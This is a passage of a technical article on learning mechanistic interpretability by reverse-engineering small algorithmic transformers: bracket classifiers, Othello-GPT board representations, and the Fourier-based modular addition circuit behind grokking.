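# Reverse-engineering small algorithmic transformers as interpretability training

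## What the exercises are and how to choose one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its behaviour, using its weights (the numbers learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes on a particular input). Researchers most want to understand large language models, but these are too big to take apart piece by piece. Learners therefore usually begin with a toy algorithmic model, which is a transformer (the kind of network that underlies language models) with only a few layers, trained on one artificial task that has an exact rule. The task might be to tell whether a string of brackets balances, or to add two numbers modulo 113.

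The learner starts with the trained model, including all its weights, and the task rule, which gives the correct output for every input. They have to describe the learned mechanism, meaning the computation the network actually carries out, and provide tests that could have shown the description to be wrong. The learner already knows that nearly all the model's answers are correct, but this is little evidence for any particular mechanism, because several quite different computations would give the same answers.

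### A transformer on four brackets

The string `())(` has two opening and two closing brackets, but it is unbalanced because the third character closes a bracket when none is open.

The model first splits the string into tokens, here one per bracket plus a special start token, and turns each into a vector that encodes both the token and its position. These five vectors are the initial state of the residual stream, the set of vectors, one per position, that every layer reads from and adds to. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Tracr* as a type of memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones.

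An attention head moves information from some positions to others. Write the residual stream as a matrix x with one row per token. The head then computes

A = softmax(x · W_QK · xᵀ)  and  output = A · x · W_OV

W_QK gives every pair of positions a score, and the softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one. W_OV determines what the head copies from the heavily weighted positions and where in the residual stream the copy goes. Suppose a head at the start position spreads its attention evenly over the four brackets, and W_OV turns an opening bracket into +1 and a closing bracket into −1. The head adds (1 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0 to the stream, which correctly indicates equal counts. It would also add 0 for the balanced string `(())`, so this head alone cannot tell the two strings apart.

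An MLP, the part of a layer that applies a nonlinear function at each position separately, can turn such a number into something close to a yes or a no. The network needs more than the counts to reject `())(`. Checking the running depth (1, 0, −1, 0) for negative values would be enough. Finally, the model multiplies the last vector at the start position by another matrix to get two logits, the scores for "balanced" and "unbalanced" before they become probabilities.

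These exercises mostly use four techniques. *Logit attribution* splits a logit into the amounts that each component contributed. This is possible because layers only add to the residual stream, so a logit is a sum (apart from a rescaling step in many models). *Ablation* removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average, to see what depends on it. *Activation patching* copies an internal activation from one input's run into another's. For example, a learner might save one head's output on `(())`, insert it during the run on `())(`, and see whether the verdict flips. Both strings have two brackets of each kind, so a flip would mean that the head carries information about order. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a quantity, such as nesting depth, from the activations.

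These methods give different kinds of evidence. A probe can find a quantity that no later layer uses, and logit attribution misses the effects a component has through later layers. Ablation and patching change the computation, so they can support a causal claim, but the result can depend on what replaces the original activations. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried several kinds of ablation on networks whose working parts they had fixed in advance. Only those parts affected the output when they substituted average activations, but other parts also appeared to matter when they substituted zeros.

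### What is known in advance

The task rule is known in these exercises, and so are the intermediate values that a sensible program would compute, such as the depth after each bracket. A learner can calculate these values for as many strings as they like and then look for them in the activations. But nobody knows at the outset what mechanism a trained model uses, so learners who say that these tasks have a known answer are only partly right. The network may hold other quantities, hold the expected ones in an odd form, or rely on a shortcut that happens to work on the training data.

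The mechanism is known beforehand only when someone has built it into the model, as the compiler Tracr does. Tracr takes a program in RASP, a small language for describing transformer computations, and produces weights that implement it. Operations on single positions become MLPs, operations that move information become attention heads, and each variable gets its own labelled directions in the residual stream. One example program checks whether brackets are balanced. At each position it subtracts the fraction of closing brackets so far from the fraction of opening ones, then checks that no value is negative and that the last is zero. On `())(` the values are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0, so the string fails because the third value is negative. Learners can test their patching code on a compiled model first, because they already know the correct result.

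Lindner and colleagues also showed how easily training can change a mechanism. They took a compiled model that sorts numbers and trained a projection to compress its residual stream into fewer dimensions. The training objective rewarded the compressed model for matching the original's layer outputs as well as for sorting correctly. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between the two models' layer outputs stayed around 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The compiled model had stored each number's target position as a choice among separate dimensions, while the compressed one seemed to store it as a single magnitude. If a mechanism can change even when training rewards matching the original at every layer, correct outputs alone are weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

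Compiled models are also unrealistically tidy, with mostly zero weights and no two variables sharing a direction. InterpBench offers a compromise with 86 small transformers, which Gupta and colleagues trained by ordinary gradient descent to follow a chosen circuit, meaning a set of components that together do the task. During training they swapped activations in the target program and the network at the same time, and penalised the network when the two outputs differed. An earlier version of this method let components outside the circuit influence the output, so the new version also penalises the network when swapping one of those components' activations changes the output. The resulting weights look much more like a normally trained model's than compiled weights do.

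Researchers can use these models to check an interpretability method against a known circuit. Earlier comparisons had found no clear difference between two automatic circuit-finding methods, ACDC and Subnetwork Probing, but on InterpBench ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). However, Gupta and colleagues concede that the odd result with zero ablation may mean their circuits are "not entirely true", though zero ablation also has a reputation for being unreliable.

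### From MLAB to ARENA

The best-known guided exercises go back to the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Lightcone Infrastructure ran for three weeks in Berkeley in January 2022. Buck Shlegeris and Ned Ruggeri designed the curriculum, according to the announcement, *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*. There were 28 participants, according to *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp*. Redwood Research ran the bootcamp once more in August 2022 and has no plans for another.

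In their report on the second run of ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) in 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall name MLAB and Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum as the programme's main sources. They say much of the interpretability part draws on open-source material by the researcher Neel Nanda. The bracket task has its own link to Redwood Research, whose researchers had analysed the workings of a small bracket classifier. Redwood later listed that work among the examples for projects in REMIX, its interpretability programme.

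Toy models now take up a smaller share of ARENA than they once did. O'Rourke and McDougall thought in 2023 that interpretability took up too much of the course. *New ARENA material*, a post from early 2026, announced a chapter on alignment science, with exercises on misaligned language models and on reasoning models. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, counted twelve exercise sets in the interpretability chapter in August 2026. Four of them, all electives, concern toy models: the bracket classifier, modular arithmetic, Othello-GPT (a network trained on move sequences from the board game) and superposition (when a network represents more features than it has dimensions). The *ARENA 9.0 call for applicants*, for the October and November 2026 run, lists grokking (a sudden late rise in accuracy on unseen data, the subject of the modular arithmetic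 set) and superposition among the topics open to participants who have finished the core exercises.

### The choices open to a learner

ARENA's notebooks give the most help. They break an analysis into short functions for the learner to write, and provide explanations, hints, worked solutions, and tests that compare each function with its expected behaviour. This is good practice in handling activations and running interventions, but the tests check only code. Whoever wrote the notebook has already done the harder half of the job, which is choosing the hypotheses and the order in which to try them. The superposition set also differs from the other three. Kaieda describes using it to reproduce a published result in which feature vectors settle into a regular pentagon, so the learner observes a phenomenon rather than recovering an algorithm.

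ARENA used to advise against code completion, but *New ARENA material* recommends that more people use language models to move faster, completing by hand only the exercises that seem worthwhile. For someone who picks a toy model for the practice, the attention arithmetic and the interventions are probably worth doing by hand. Kaieda, who worked with a coding assistant, got stuck mostly on tensor shapes and seldom on the mathematics.

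Callum McDougall, ARENA's creator, also released a series of problems in 2023 and 2024, collected in *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp*. The learner gets a model, setup code and a task description, and must plan the investigation alone. One early model recognises palindromes. Another finds, at each point in a string, the first character that has occurred only once so far. This model has two layers of three attention heads and no MLPs, so the explanation must lie in the attention. Solvers originally sent McDougall a write-up and waited for the official solution. Learners can now check their analysis against the solution themselves, which works reasonably well if they write down their conclusions before opening it.

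The Bau Lab at Northeastern University credits McDougall's series as the inspiration for its *Mech Interp Puzzles*, which follow the same pattern. By its summer break in 2026, the lab had posted two tasks, counting the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten and finding the maximum of a list. Each puzzle comes with a starter notebook and trained weights, and the learner chooses the experiments and judges the result. The lab also publishes its training scripts, so the learner can retrain the model from a different random start and check whether the explanation still holds. The maximum task has a one-layer version for single digits and a two-layer version for two-digit numbers split into digits, so it suits someone who wants a second, slightly harder step.

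In the exercises from Transformer Circuits, Anthropic's interpretability series, the learner writes attention weights by hand instead of interpreting existing ones. The first uses two heads that each attend to the previous token. The learner fills in the matrices so that the second head also picks up one dimension from two tokens back by reading the first head's output. Later exercises build an induction head in two different ways. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and copies the token that came after it. The exercises include worked answers, but many different matrices are correct, so the way to check an answer is to multiply the matrices out. These exercises are the best way to practice the algebra of attention, but they give no practice in experimenting on an unfamiliar model.

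Alejandro Acelas combined the two in a palindrome classifier with one attention head set to zero. The solver works out what the rest of the network does, writes weights for the missing head and submits them for automatic scoring on held-out data. Acelas borrowed the idea from capture-the-flag contests in computer security, where it is indisputable whether a contestant has found the flag. Because only outputs are scored, a solver could pass by training the missing head and learn nothing, so the rules forbid gradient descent.

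The bracket notebook is among the best first exercises because the useful intermediate values are obvious, so the learner can concentrate on technique. A monthly problem is a sensible next step, since it is the first time the learner has to decide what to test. Modular addition is a poor place to begin without a guide because few people would think of the method the network uses.

### The usual order of work

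In an unguided attempt at the Bau Lab's counting task, for example, a learner might start with the data before looking inside the network. If the ten symbols are independent and equally likely, the right answer, which is the number of distinct symbols, is 6 or 7 about 70% of the time. A crude estimate would therefore do fairly well, and a learner who tests only random inputs will hardly ever see a sequence with two distinct symbols or with ten.

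It helps to write down several candidate algorithms next. The network might have a detector for each symbol and add up the ten results. It might mark the first occurrence of each symbol and count the marks. Or each position might contribute one divided by the number of copies of its symbol, so a symbol that occurs twice contributes two halves. Attention spread evenly over the copies would naturally produce these fractions. All three algorithms give the correct total on every input.

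Logit attribution and ablation then narrow down which heads and MLPs matter, and attention patterns suggest what those parts might be doing. The learner should now form a hypothesis specific enough for an experiment to disprove. For example, if a symbol appears twice, the learner can remove the second copy's contribution to the total. If the network marks first occurrences, the count should stay the same. If it adds a fraction for each copy, the count should fall by 0.5. A result that fits neither prediction is also useful, because the learner can return to the list of candidates before building on a wrong one.

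After a successful intervention, the learner looks for counterexamples among extreme inputs, such as ten identical symbols, ten different ones, or a sequence with all the repeats at one end. The learner should study the model's mistakes just as closely, because an account of the mechanism should predict where the model fails. The write-up then states the claimed mechanism, the experiments that could have disproved it, the candidate mechanisms that failed, and the inputs that remain unexplained.

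## Finding a known quantity inside a model, with brackets and Othello

The obvious quantity to look for is the nesting depth in the bracket classifier and the state of the board in Othello-GPT. The work is to show that the trained network represents this quantity and, separately, that its answers depend on it.

### Two tests for balance

A string is balanced if its running depth ends at zero, which means it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and never drops below zero. The earlier example `())(` fails only the second condition, and `(()` fails only the first.

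The trained classifier works from the other end of the string, using the share of opening brackets between a given position and the end. At the first bracket, this share covers the whole string and equals one half when there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. At later positions it must not exceed one half. If it did, some opening bracket would have no closing bracket after it to match.

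| String | Running depth, left to right | Share of opening brackets from each position to the end |
|---|---|---|
| `(()` | 1, 2, 1 | 2/3, 1/2, 0 |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 1 |

Reading a string from the left or from the right gives the same verdict, but the two directions can sort failures differently. `(()` fails both tests when read from the right, because 2/3 of its brackets are open, which is more than half. A learner who labels failures from left to right would put this string in the wrong group and might blame the model for the mismatch.

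### From the verdict back to the first layer

According to arena-in-12-weeks' *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, a study guide to the ARENA notebooks, the classifier has three layers and a 56-dimensional residual stream. Each layer has two attention heads, which can attend forwards and backwards, and an MLP with 56 neurons. Redwood Research trained a classifier of the same design on 100,000 strings of up to 40 brackets. About 92% were random strings of even length, and the rest were special cases and strings that other models had misclassified.

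The learner first splits the difference between the "unbalanced" and "balanced" logits by head. Heads 2.0 and 2.1 in the last layer (layer 2, heads 0 and 1, counting from zero) stand out. The learner then plots each string by these two heads' contributions and colours it by the type of failure. In the guide's plot of 3,604 strings, the balanced ones are near the origin. Unequal counts move a string mainly along the axis for head 2.0, and failing the second test moves it mainly along the axis for head 2.1. The groups overlap, so each head matches one type of failure only approximately.

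Next the learner asks where head 2.0 gets its information. It copies from the position of the first bracket, and the useful signal there starts with head 0.0 in the first layer. Much like the averaging head in the earlier example, it spreads its attention roughly evenly, here over the current position and everything after it, and writes opening and closing brackets in nearly opposite directions. If those directions are v and −v, and p is the share of opening brackets, the output is

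p·v − (1 − p)·v = (2p − 1)·v

This tally is v/3 for `(()`, but only 0.05v for a string with 21 opening and 19 closing brackets.

The MLPs turn the tally into a test for equal counts. Their neurons apply ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For a tally t, the expression ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 0.05) rises from 0 to 0.05 as t does, then stays flat. Adding the same expression with −t in place of t covers strings with too many closing brackets. The sum is zero when the counts match and 0.05 for any imbalance of at least that size. The trained neurons are less tidy, but they also separate zero from nonzero tallies fairly sharply. Head 2.0 then carries the result to the start position, which determines the verdict.

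Most of this evidence is correlational, so arena-in-12-weeks suggests testing the circuit by patching head 0.0. If the account is right, inserting the head's output at the first bracket of `((()` into a run on `(())` should make head 2.0 push towards "unbalanced". It also warns that tracing a path by multiplying matrices is an approximation, because the layers rescale their inputs nonlinearly, and that the evidence for head 2.1's part of the circuit is weaker.

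An optional exercise is to find strings that the model misclassifies, and the circuit suggests where to look. The string should start with an opening bracket, have equal counts, and fail the second test at a single position by a tiny margin. One candidate is `())(` followed by 18 opening and then 18 closing brackets. At the fourth bracket the share is 19/37, or about 0.514, and everywhere else it is at most one half. In `())(` alone, the share at the same bracket is 1, so the longer string should be much harder for the model to classify. If it is easy, the explanation of the circuit is incomplete.

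### Swapping what an explanation calls interchangeable

Redwood's researchers had explained their classifier in much this way, and in 2022 they tested the explanation with a method they call causal scrubbing. The method is based on the idea that an explanation implies that many activations are interchangeable. For example, if head 2.0 carries only the result of the equal-count test, its outputs on any two strings with equal counts should be interchangeable.

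The researchers therefore took a string and replaced the head's output with its output on a random string that gave the same result on the test. They did the same for the other heads in the explanation. For every part of the model that was unimportant according to the explanation, they substituted activations from an unrelated random string. They then measured how well the altered model classified the original string. On their scale, the intact model scores 100% and a model whose outputs are shuffled among the strings scores 0%.

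The first explanation, in which heads 1.0 and 2.0 carried the equal-count test and head 2.1 carried the other test, scored 88%. But head 2.0 also pushed towards "unbalanced" on strings such as `)(()`, which have equal counts but start with a closing bracket. When the researchers changed the claimed feature to "equal counts and an opening bracket first", the score rose to 93%. The 88% score didn't reveal the mistake because the two features agree on most strings. A learner could easily miss it too, since the study guide's plot leaves out strings that start with a closing bracket.

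More detailed claims scored lower. When the researchers treated head 2.1 as checking each position separately, the score was 77%. It rose to 84% once they allowed for head 0.0 attending slightly to earlier brackets as well as later ones. The explanation that combined the details for both heads scored 72%.

That result looks much worse beside a comparison the researchers added later. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57, compared with 1.22 for the scrubbed model. On the researchers' own scale, the constant guess would score about 87%. They replied that the classifier is extremely confident, so every error adds a lot to the loss, and that rescaling the scrubbed model's outputs would probably put it well ahead of the constant guess. The scrubbed model did classify 82% of strings correctly,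 while always answering "unbalanced" would get about 74%. The test supports the rough division of labour between the heads, but the detailed account leaves out much of what the model does.

A higher score can also be misleading. The researchers made the 77% explanation more specific by drawing different parts of head 2.1's input from different strings, and the score rose to 84%. They thought the gain was spurious because mixing the strings had diluted signals that the explanation did not account for. As a remedy, they suggested having an adversary pick the most damaging swap that the explanation permits.

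### Reading the board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs far from where it was played, so working out the board from a list of moves takes nontrivial computation.

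In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the next move in Othello. It had eight layers, eight heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Its vocabulary was the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc, and it was never given the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on human championship games had an error rate of 5.17%. To check for memorisation, they trained another model on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

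The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong at least 20.4% of the time. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reduced this to 1.7%. A nonlinear probe can do some computation itself, so it might in principle work out the board from a record of the moves. As a control for this, the same kind of probe was trained on an untrained network. It was wrong about 26% of the time, so training had evidently added something new to the activations.

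This still left open whether the model used the board. Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe gave a different colour for it. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because otherwise those layers would bring back information from the original board. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per case without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could reach, the averages were 2.59 and 0.06. The model could never have met those boards in training and so is unlikely to have memorised what to do on them, which makes this strong evidence that its predictions depend on the board representation.

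### Mine and theirs

The results seemed to show that the model stores the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda was suspicious of this, as described in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a follow-up that took about 20 hours. Gradient descent against a nonlinear probe is a powerful tool, and Nanda expected simpler methods to work if the representation had been understood properly.

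The clue came from neurons that fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and the reverse on even moves. The model predicts moves for both players, and an arrangement that makes a move legal for one player makes it legal for the other when the colours are swapped. The model could therefore track whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white.

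The earlier linear probes failed because recovering a disc's colour from this representation requires multiplication. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let s be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour, with black as +1, is then the product s·m. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of s and m, and any weight on m that gives the right colour on black's turns gives the wrong one on white's. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which is probably what the original nonlinear probes did.

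In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the new labels to get up to 99.6% accuracy from linear probes. With black and white as the labels, linear probes stayed at about 75% and nonlinear ones peaked at 98.7%. The new labels also made editing simpler. When they added one vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer, the model's predictions changed to fit the new board. Predictions averaged 0.10 errors after flipping a disc, compared with the 0.12 they reported for the gradient method, and 0.02 after erasing one, compared with 0.11.

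The failed probe showed only that the model had no linear code for one set of labels. Before deciding that a representation is complicated, a learner should try relabelling the quantity to fit the model's task. Splitting the Othello data by turn would have exposed the problem, because a probe trained only on black's turns works well on those turns but gives mostly reversed answers on white's.

Other researchers have reproduced the result. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) rebuilt the linear probes and got nearly perfect edits. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear representation appears even in a single-layer model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to other architectures, including T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and treats the results as more direct evidence that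 such models learn the board.

### How the model computes the board

None of this explains how the model computes the board from the moves. A person would update the board after each move, but the network cannot easily do this because the finished board for one move exists only in the later layers, and the early layers at the next move cannot access it. The network has to compute each board from scratch within eight layers.

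In 2024, researchers whom Nanda was mentoring found that Othello-GPT works out the state of the board largely with local rules. One neuron in layer 1 in effect applies the rule "if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as theirs". It does not apply the same rule elsewhere on the board, and it sometimes fires when it should not, so later layers have to correct the mistake. The researchers' best guess was that the model uses many such heuristics and no compact algorithm, though they could not rule out a compact algorithm.

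They found similar specialisation in the step from board to move. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, and neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. But removing such neurons from layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by only 1.5% on average, so no single neuron matters much.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, training small decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the board, the last move and the discs it had flipped. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation. They also removed the neurons tied to one pattern that makes a move legal, then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. Outside the centre of the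 board, the move lost over 99% of its probability in 7.7% of the first group and 0.76% of the second. The tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do what the trees describe. But in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues accept that they are missing other mechanisms.

The model may predict some legal moves without using the full board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest at which the model had the right set of legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes had the moves at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. With few empty squares left, a simpler rule may often be enough. Yet editing the model's internal board late in the game still changed its predictions as expected, with 0.112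 errors on average against 1.988 without the edit. Using the board seems to be one of several ways the model finds legal moves, and a successful intervention does not show that it is the only one.

### Does Othello-GPT have a world model?

The disagreement is partly about what "world model" means. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, use the term for an internal representation that is sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of whatever process generates the data. Othello-GPT clearly has one in this sense, even if it computes the board from hundreds of local heuristics, because the definition doesn't depend on how the representation is computed. It is harder to say how much of the model's behaviour the board explains. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) takes a sensible middle position, that a network which fits the definition only approximately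 has a world model that partly explains what it does. It gives Othello-GPT, with its brittle heuristics, as an example.

Chawla and colleagues also tested whether the representation is tied to one set of rules. They trained models on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant, such as one that deletes trapped discs instead of flipping them. A probe trained on one game could edit the model's representation of the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe, even where the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. Another variant kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The directions for the two games then had a cosine similarity of about 0.03, but a single rotation in each layer raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The models had evidently learned a structure that did not depend on how the squares were named.

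A model's behaviour can also suggest that it lacks a representation it actually has, as a case from outside Othello shows. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues concluded that a transformer trained on routes through New York was "very far from recovering the true street map". *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) finds an accurate map of intersections and streets inside a model trained on random walks through Manhattan, and confirms through interventions that the model uses the map to navigate. Many of the model's errors came from a weak signal for its current position, and strengthening that signal restored much of the lost performance. Someone studying Othello-GPT's rare illegal moves could similarly check whether its internal board is wrong by reading it with a probe just before each one. If it is, the fault lies in the early layers that compute the board; otherwise, the learner should look at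 the later layers that turn it into moves.

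## Working out an unknown algorithm in modular addition

With brackets and Othello, a learner can guess in advance roughly what the network should compute, but this is harder with modular addition. To add 70 and 60 modulo 113, a person gets 130 and subtracts 113. Knowing this method doesn't help the learner guess what the network does.

### A network that memorises first

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task. Its input is three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and it gives its answer at the equals sign. It has a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data), using weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards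 zero.

The network soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on most of the pairs it hadn't seen. Its accuracy on those pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. This late, sudden rise is called grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues first reported in 2022.

A full run of the experiment now takes about 21 minutes on an L4 GPU, or roughly three hours on an ordinary CPU, according to 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, which also provides 400 saved checkpoints. The lab's run passed 99% accuracy on the training pairs at epoch 136 and 90% on unseen pairs at epoch 10,017. The model's embeddings hardly changed after epoch 15,000, so a learner could stop there and save more than half the time.

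### Addition as rotation

The network puts the numbers on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and p is the modulus. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The network doesn't have to subtract p when the sum reaches p or more, because whole turns lead back to the same point.

The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention heads and the MLP combine them using the identities for adding angles:

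cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The output weights then give each candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this last step is a weighted sum, which a matrix can compute. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

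Take p = 5, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4. The two angles are 216° and 288°, which add up to 504°, or 144° after subtracting a full turn. The number 2 is also at 144°, so c = 2 scores 1. Its neighbours c = 1 and c = 3 are 72° away and score 0.309, while c = 0 and c = 4 are 144° away and score −0.809. The network correctly answers 2.

With p = 113 the points are much closer together. The nearest wrong answer is about 3.2° away and scores 0.998, just below the right answer's score of 1. To be as confident as the trained network, a model with one frequency would have to multiply its scores by roughly 10,000. That would need large weights, which weight decay penalises.

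Adding up several frequencies solves this because each one arranges the numbers in a different order around its circle. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, but at k = 35 the same answer scores −0.990. The network therefore computes

logit for c = Σ αₖ·cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where αₖ is the weight of frequency k. The trained network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights of 1, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores only 2.59.

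The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with the modulus p. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that a number of random frequencies proportional to log p is enough to give the right answer a reasonable lead over the wrong answers. By their formula, four random frequencies at p = 113 produce a lead of more than 0.4 at least half the time.

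### Gathering the evidence

A learner who doesn't know the algorithm can start by plotting activations over all pairs (a, b). Nanda and colleagues saw regular waves in these plots, with frequency 35 in one head's attention to the token a and frequency 42 in the first MLP neuron's activation. The waves were a reason to try a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, but waves alone don't show how the network combines a and b.

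The next step is to take the Fourier transform of the embedding matrix across the 113 numbers. An arbitrary lookup table would spread its strength over all 56 possible frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found appreciable strength at only six, and later parts of the network used five of them.

A common mistake is to look for the circle in a plot of the embedding's two largest principal components (the directions in which it varies most). In 575-lab's run, four frequencies had similar strength, so that plot captured only 30% of the variation and looked like a blob even after the network had generalised. Projecting the embedding onto one frequency at a time revealed four clean circles.

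The ordinary Fourier transform can also be the wrong tool for a related task, modular multiplication, where earlier work found all frequencies in use and no clear structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead analyses a trained transformer using waves suited to multiplication, with each number written as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 5, for example, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so their product is 2⁵, which equals 2. Multiplying the numbers means adding the exponents, so the circle method applies again. Changing the description helps here much as describing pieces as "mine" and "theirs" did with Othello-GPT.

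Nanda and colleagues then fitted each neuron's activation with sines, cosines and their pairwise products at a single frequency. The fit explained more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. The neurons fell into groups by frequency, and each group affected the logits almost entirely through the sine and cosine of its frequency.

The researchers checked the proposed formula at two later points in the computation. Ten directions closely approximated the matrix from neurons to logits, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. The weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

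All of this evidence is correlational, so the last step is ablation. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits clearly raised the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the discarded part was evidently noise or leftover memorisation. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a model would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

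These ablations are strong evidence that the network depends on the five frequencies, but weaker evidence about how it multiplies the sines and cosines of a and b, because any method whose output relies on the same frequencies would pass the same tests.

### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could measure when during training the network began to use them. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits, so it falls as the rotation method improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so they should mostly survive this removal, but answers that come from rotation should not.

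The two measures divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training and excluded loss fell together; restricted loss stayed high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall; training and test loss stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The weights shrank sharply and test loss suddenly dropped |

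The network had therefore built much of the rotation circuit before its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. Until then, the memorised component interfered with its answers. Memorisation and rotation both fit the training data, but rotation does so with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually pushes the network towards it. The researchers' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together.

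The frequencies develop at different times. In 575-lab's run, one circle was clean by epoch 4,100 and the other three became clean between epochs 8,400 and 10,300. This fits the result derived in *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) that networks on a related task learn Fourier features one after another, in order of importance.

Computing restricted and excluded loss requires the trained network's frequencies, so these measures explain the jump only in hindsight. The frequencies can differ even between runs with the same random seed. When 575-lab trained twice with identical settings, seed and data, tiny rounding differences on the GPU led to four frequencies in one run and five in the other. A learner who repeats the experiment should expect the same kind of circuit but not the same frequencies.

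*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) was the first version of this work. In a later review, Nanda was proud of it as proof that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network, but thought people often overrate it. The techniques are specific to modular addition and not very useful on real models. Grokking is also fragile, since a little more or less data makes the network generalise or memorise straight away. Nanda also thought people underestimate how much harder it is to interpret even a one-layer language model, and admitted that some details of the modular addition network remained unexplained.

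### Clock and Pizza

One such detail is how the network multiplies. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar networks to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, whose heads added up the embeddings regardless of their content. Both networks solved the task and put the numbers on circles, but they seemed to use those circles differently.

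Zhong and colleagues call the method of adding angles the Clock. The other method, which they call the Pizza, averages the two points, which usually gives a point inside the circle:

average = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum modulo p have averages on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line. It has to ignore which side of the centre the point is on, and absolute values are enough for that, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, so the Pizza doesn't need attention to multiply anything. Its score for c is

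|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

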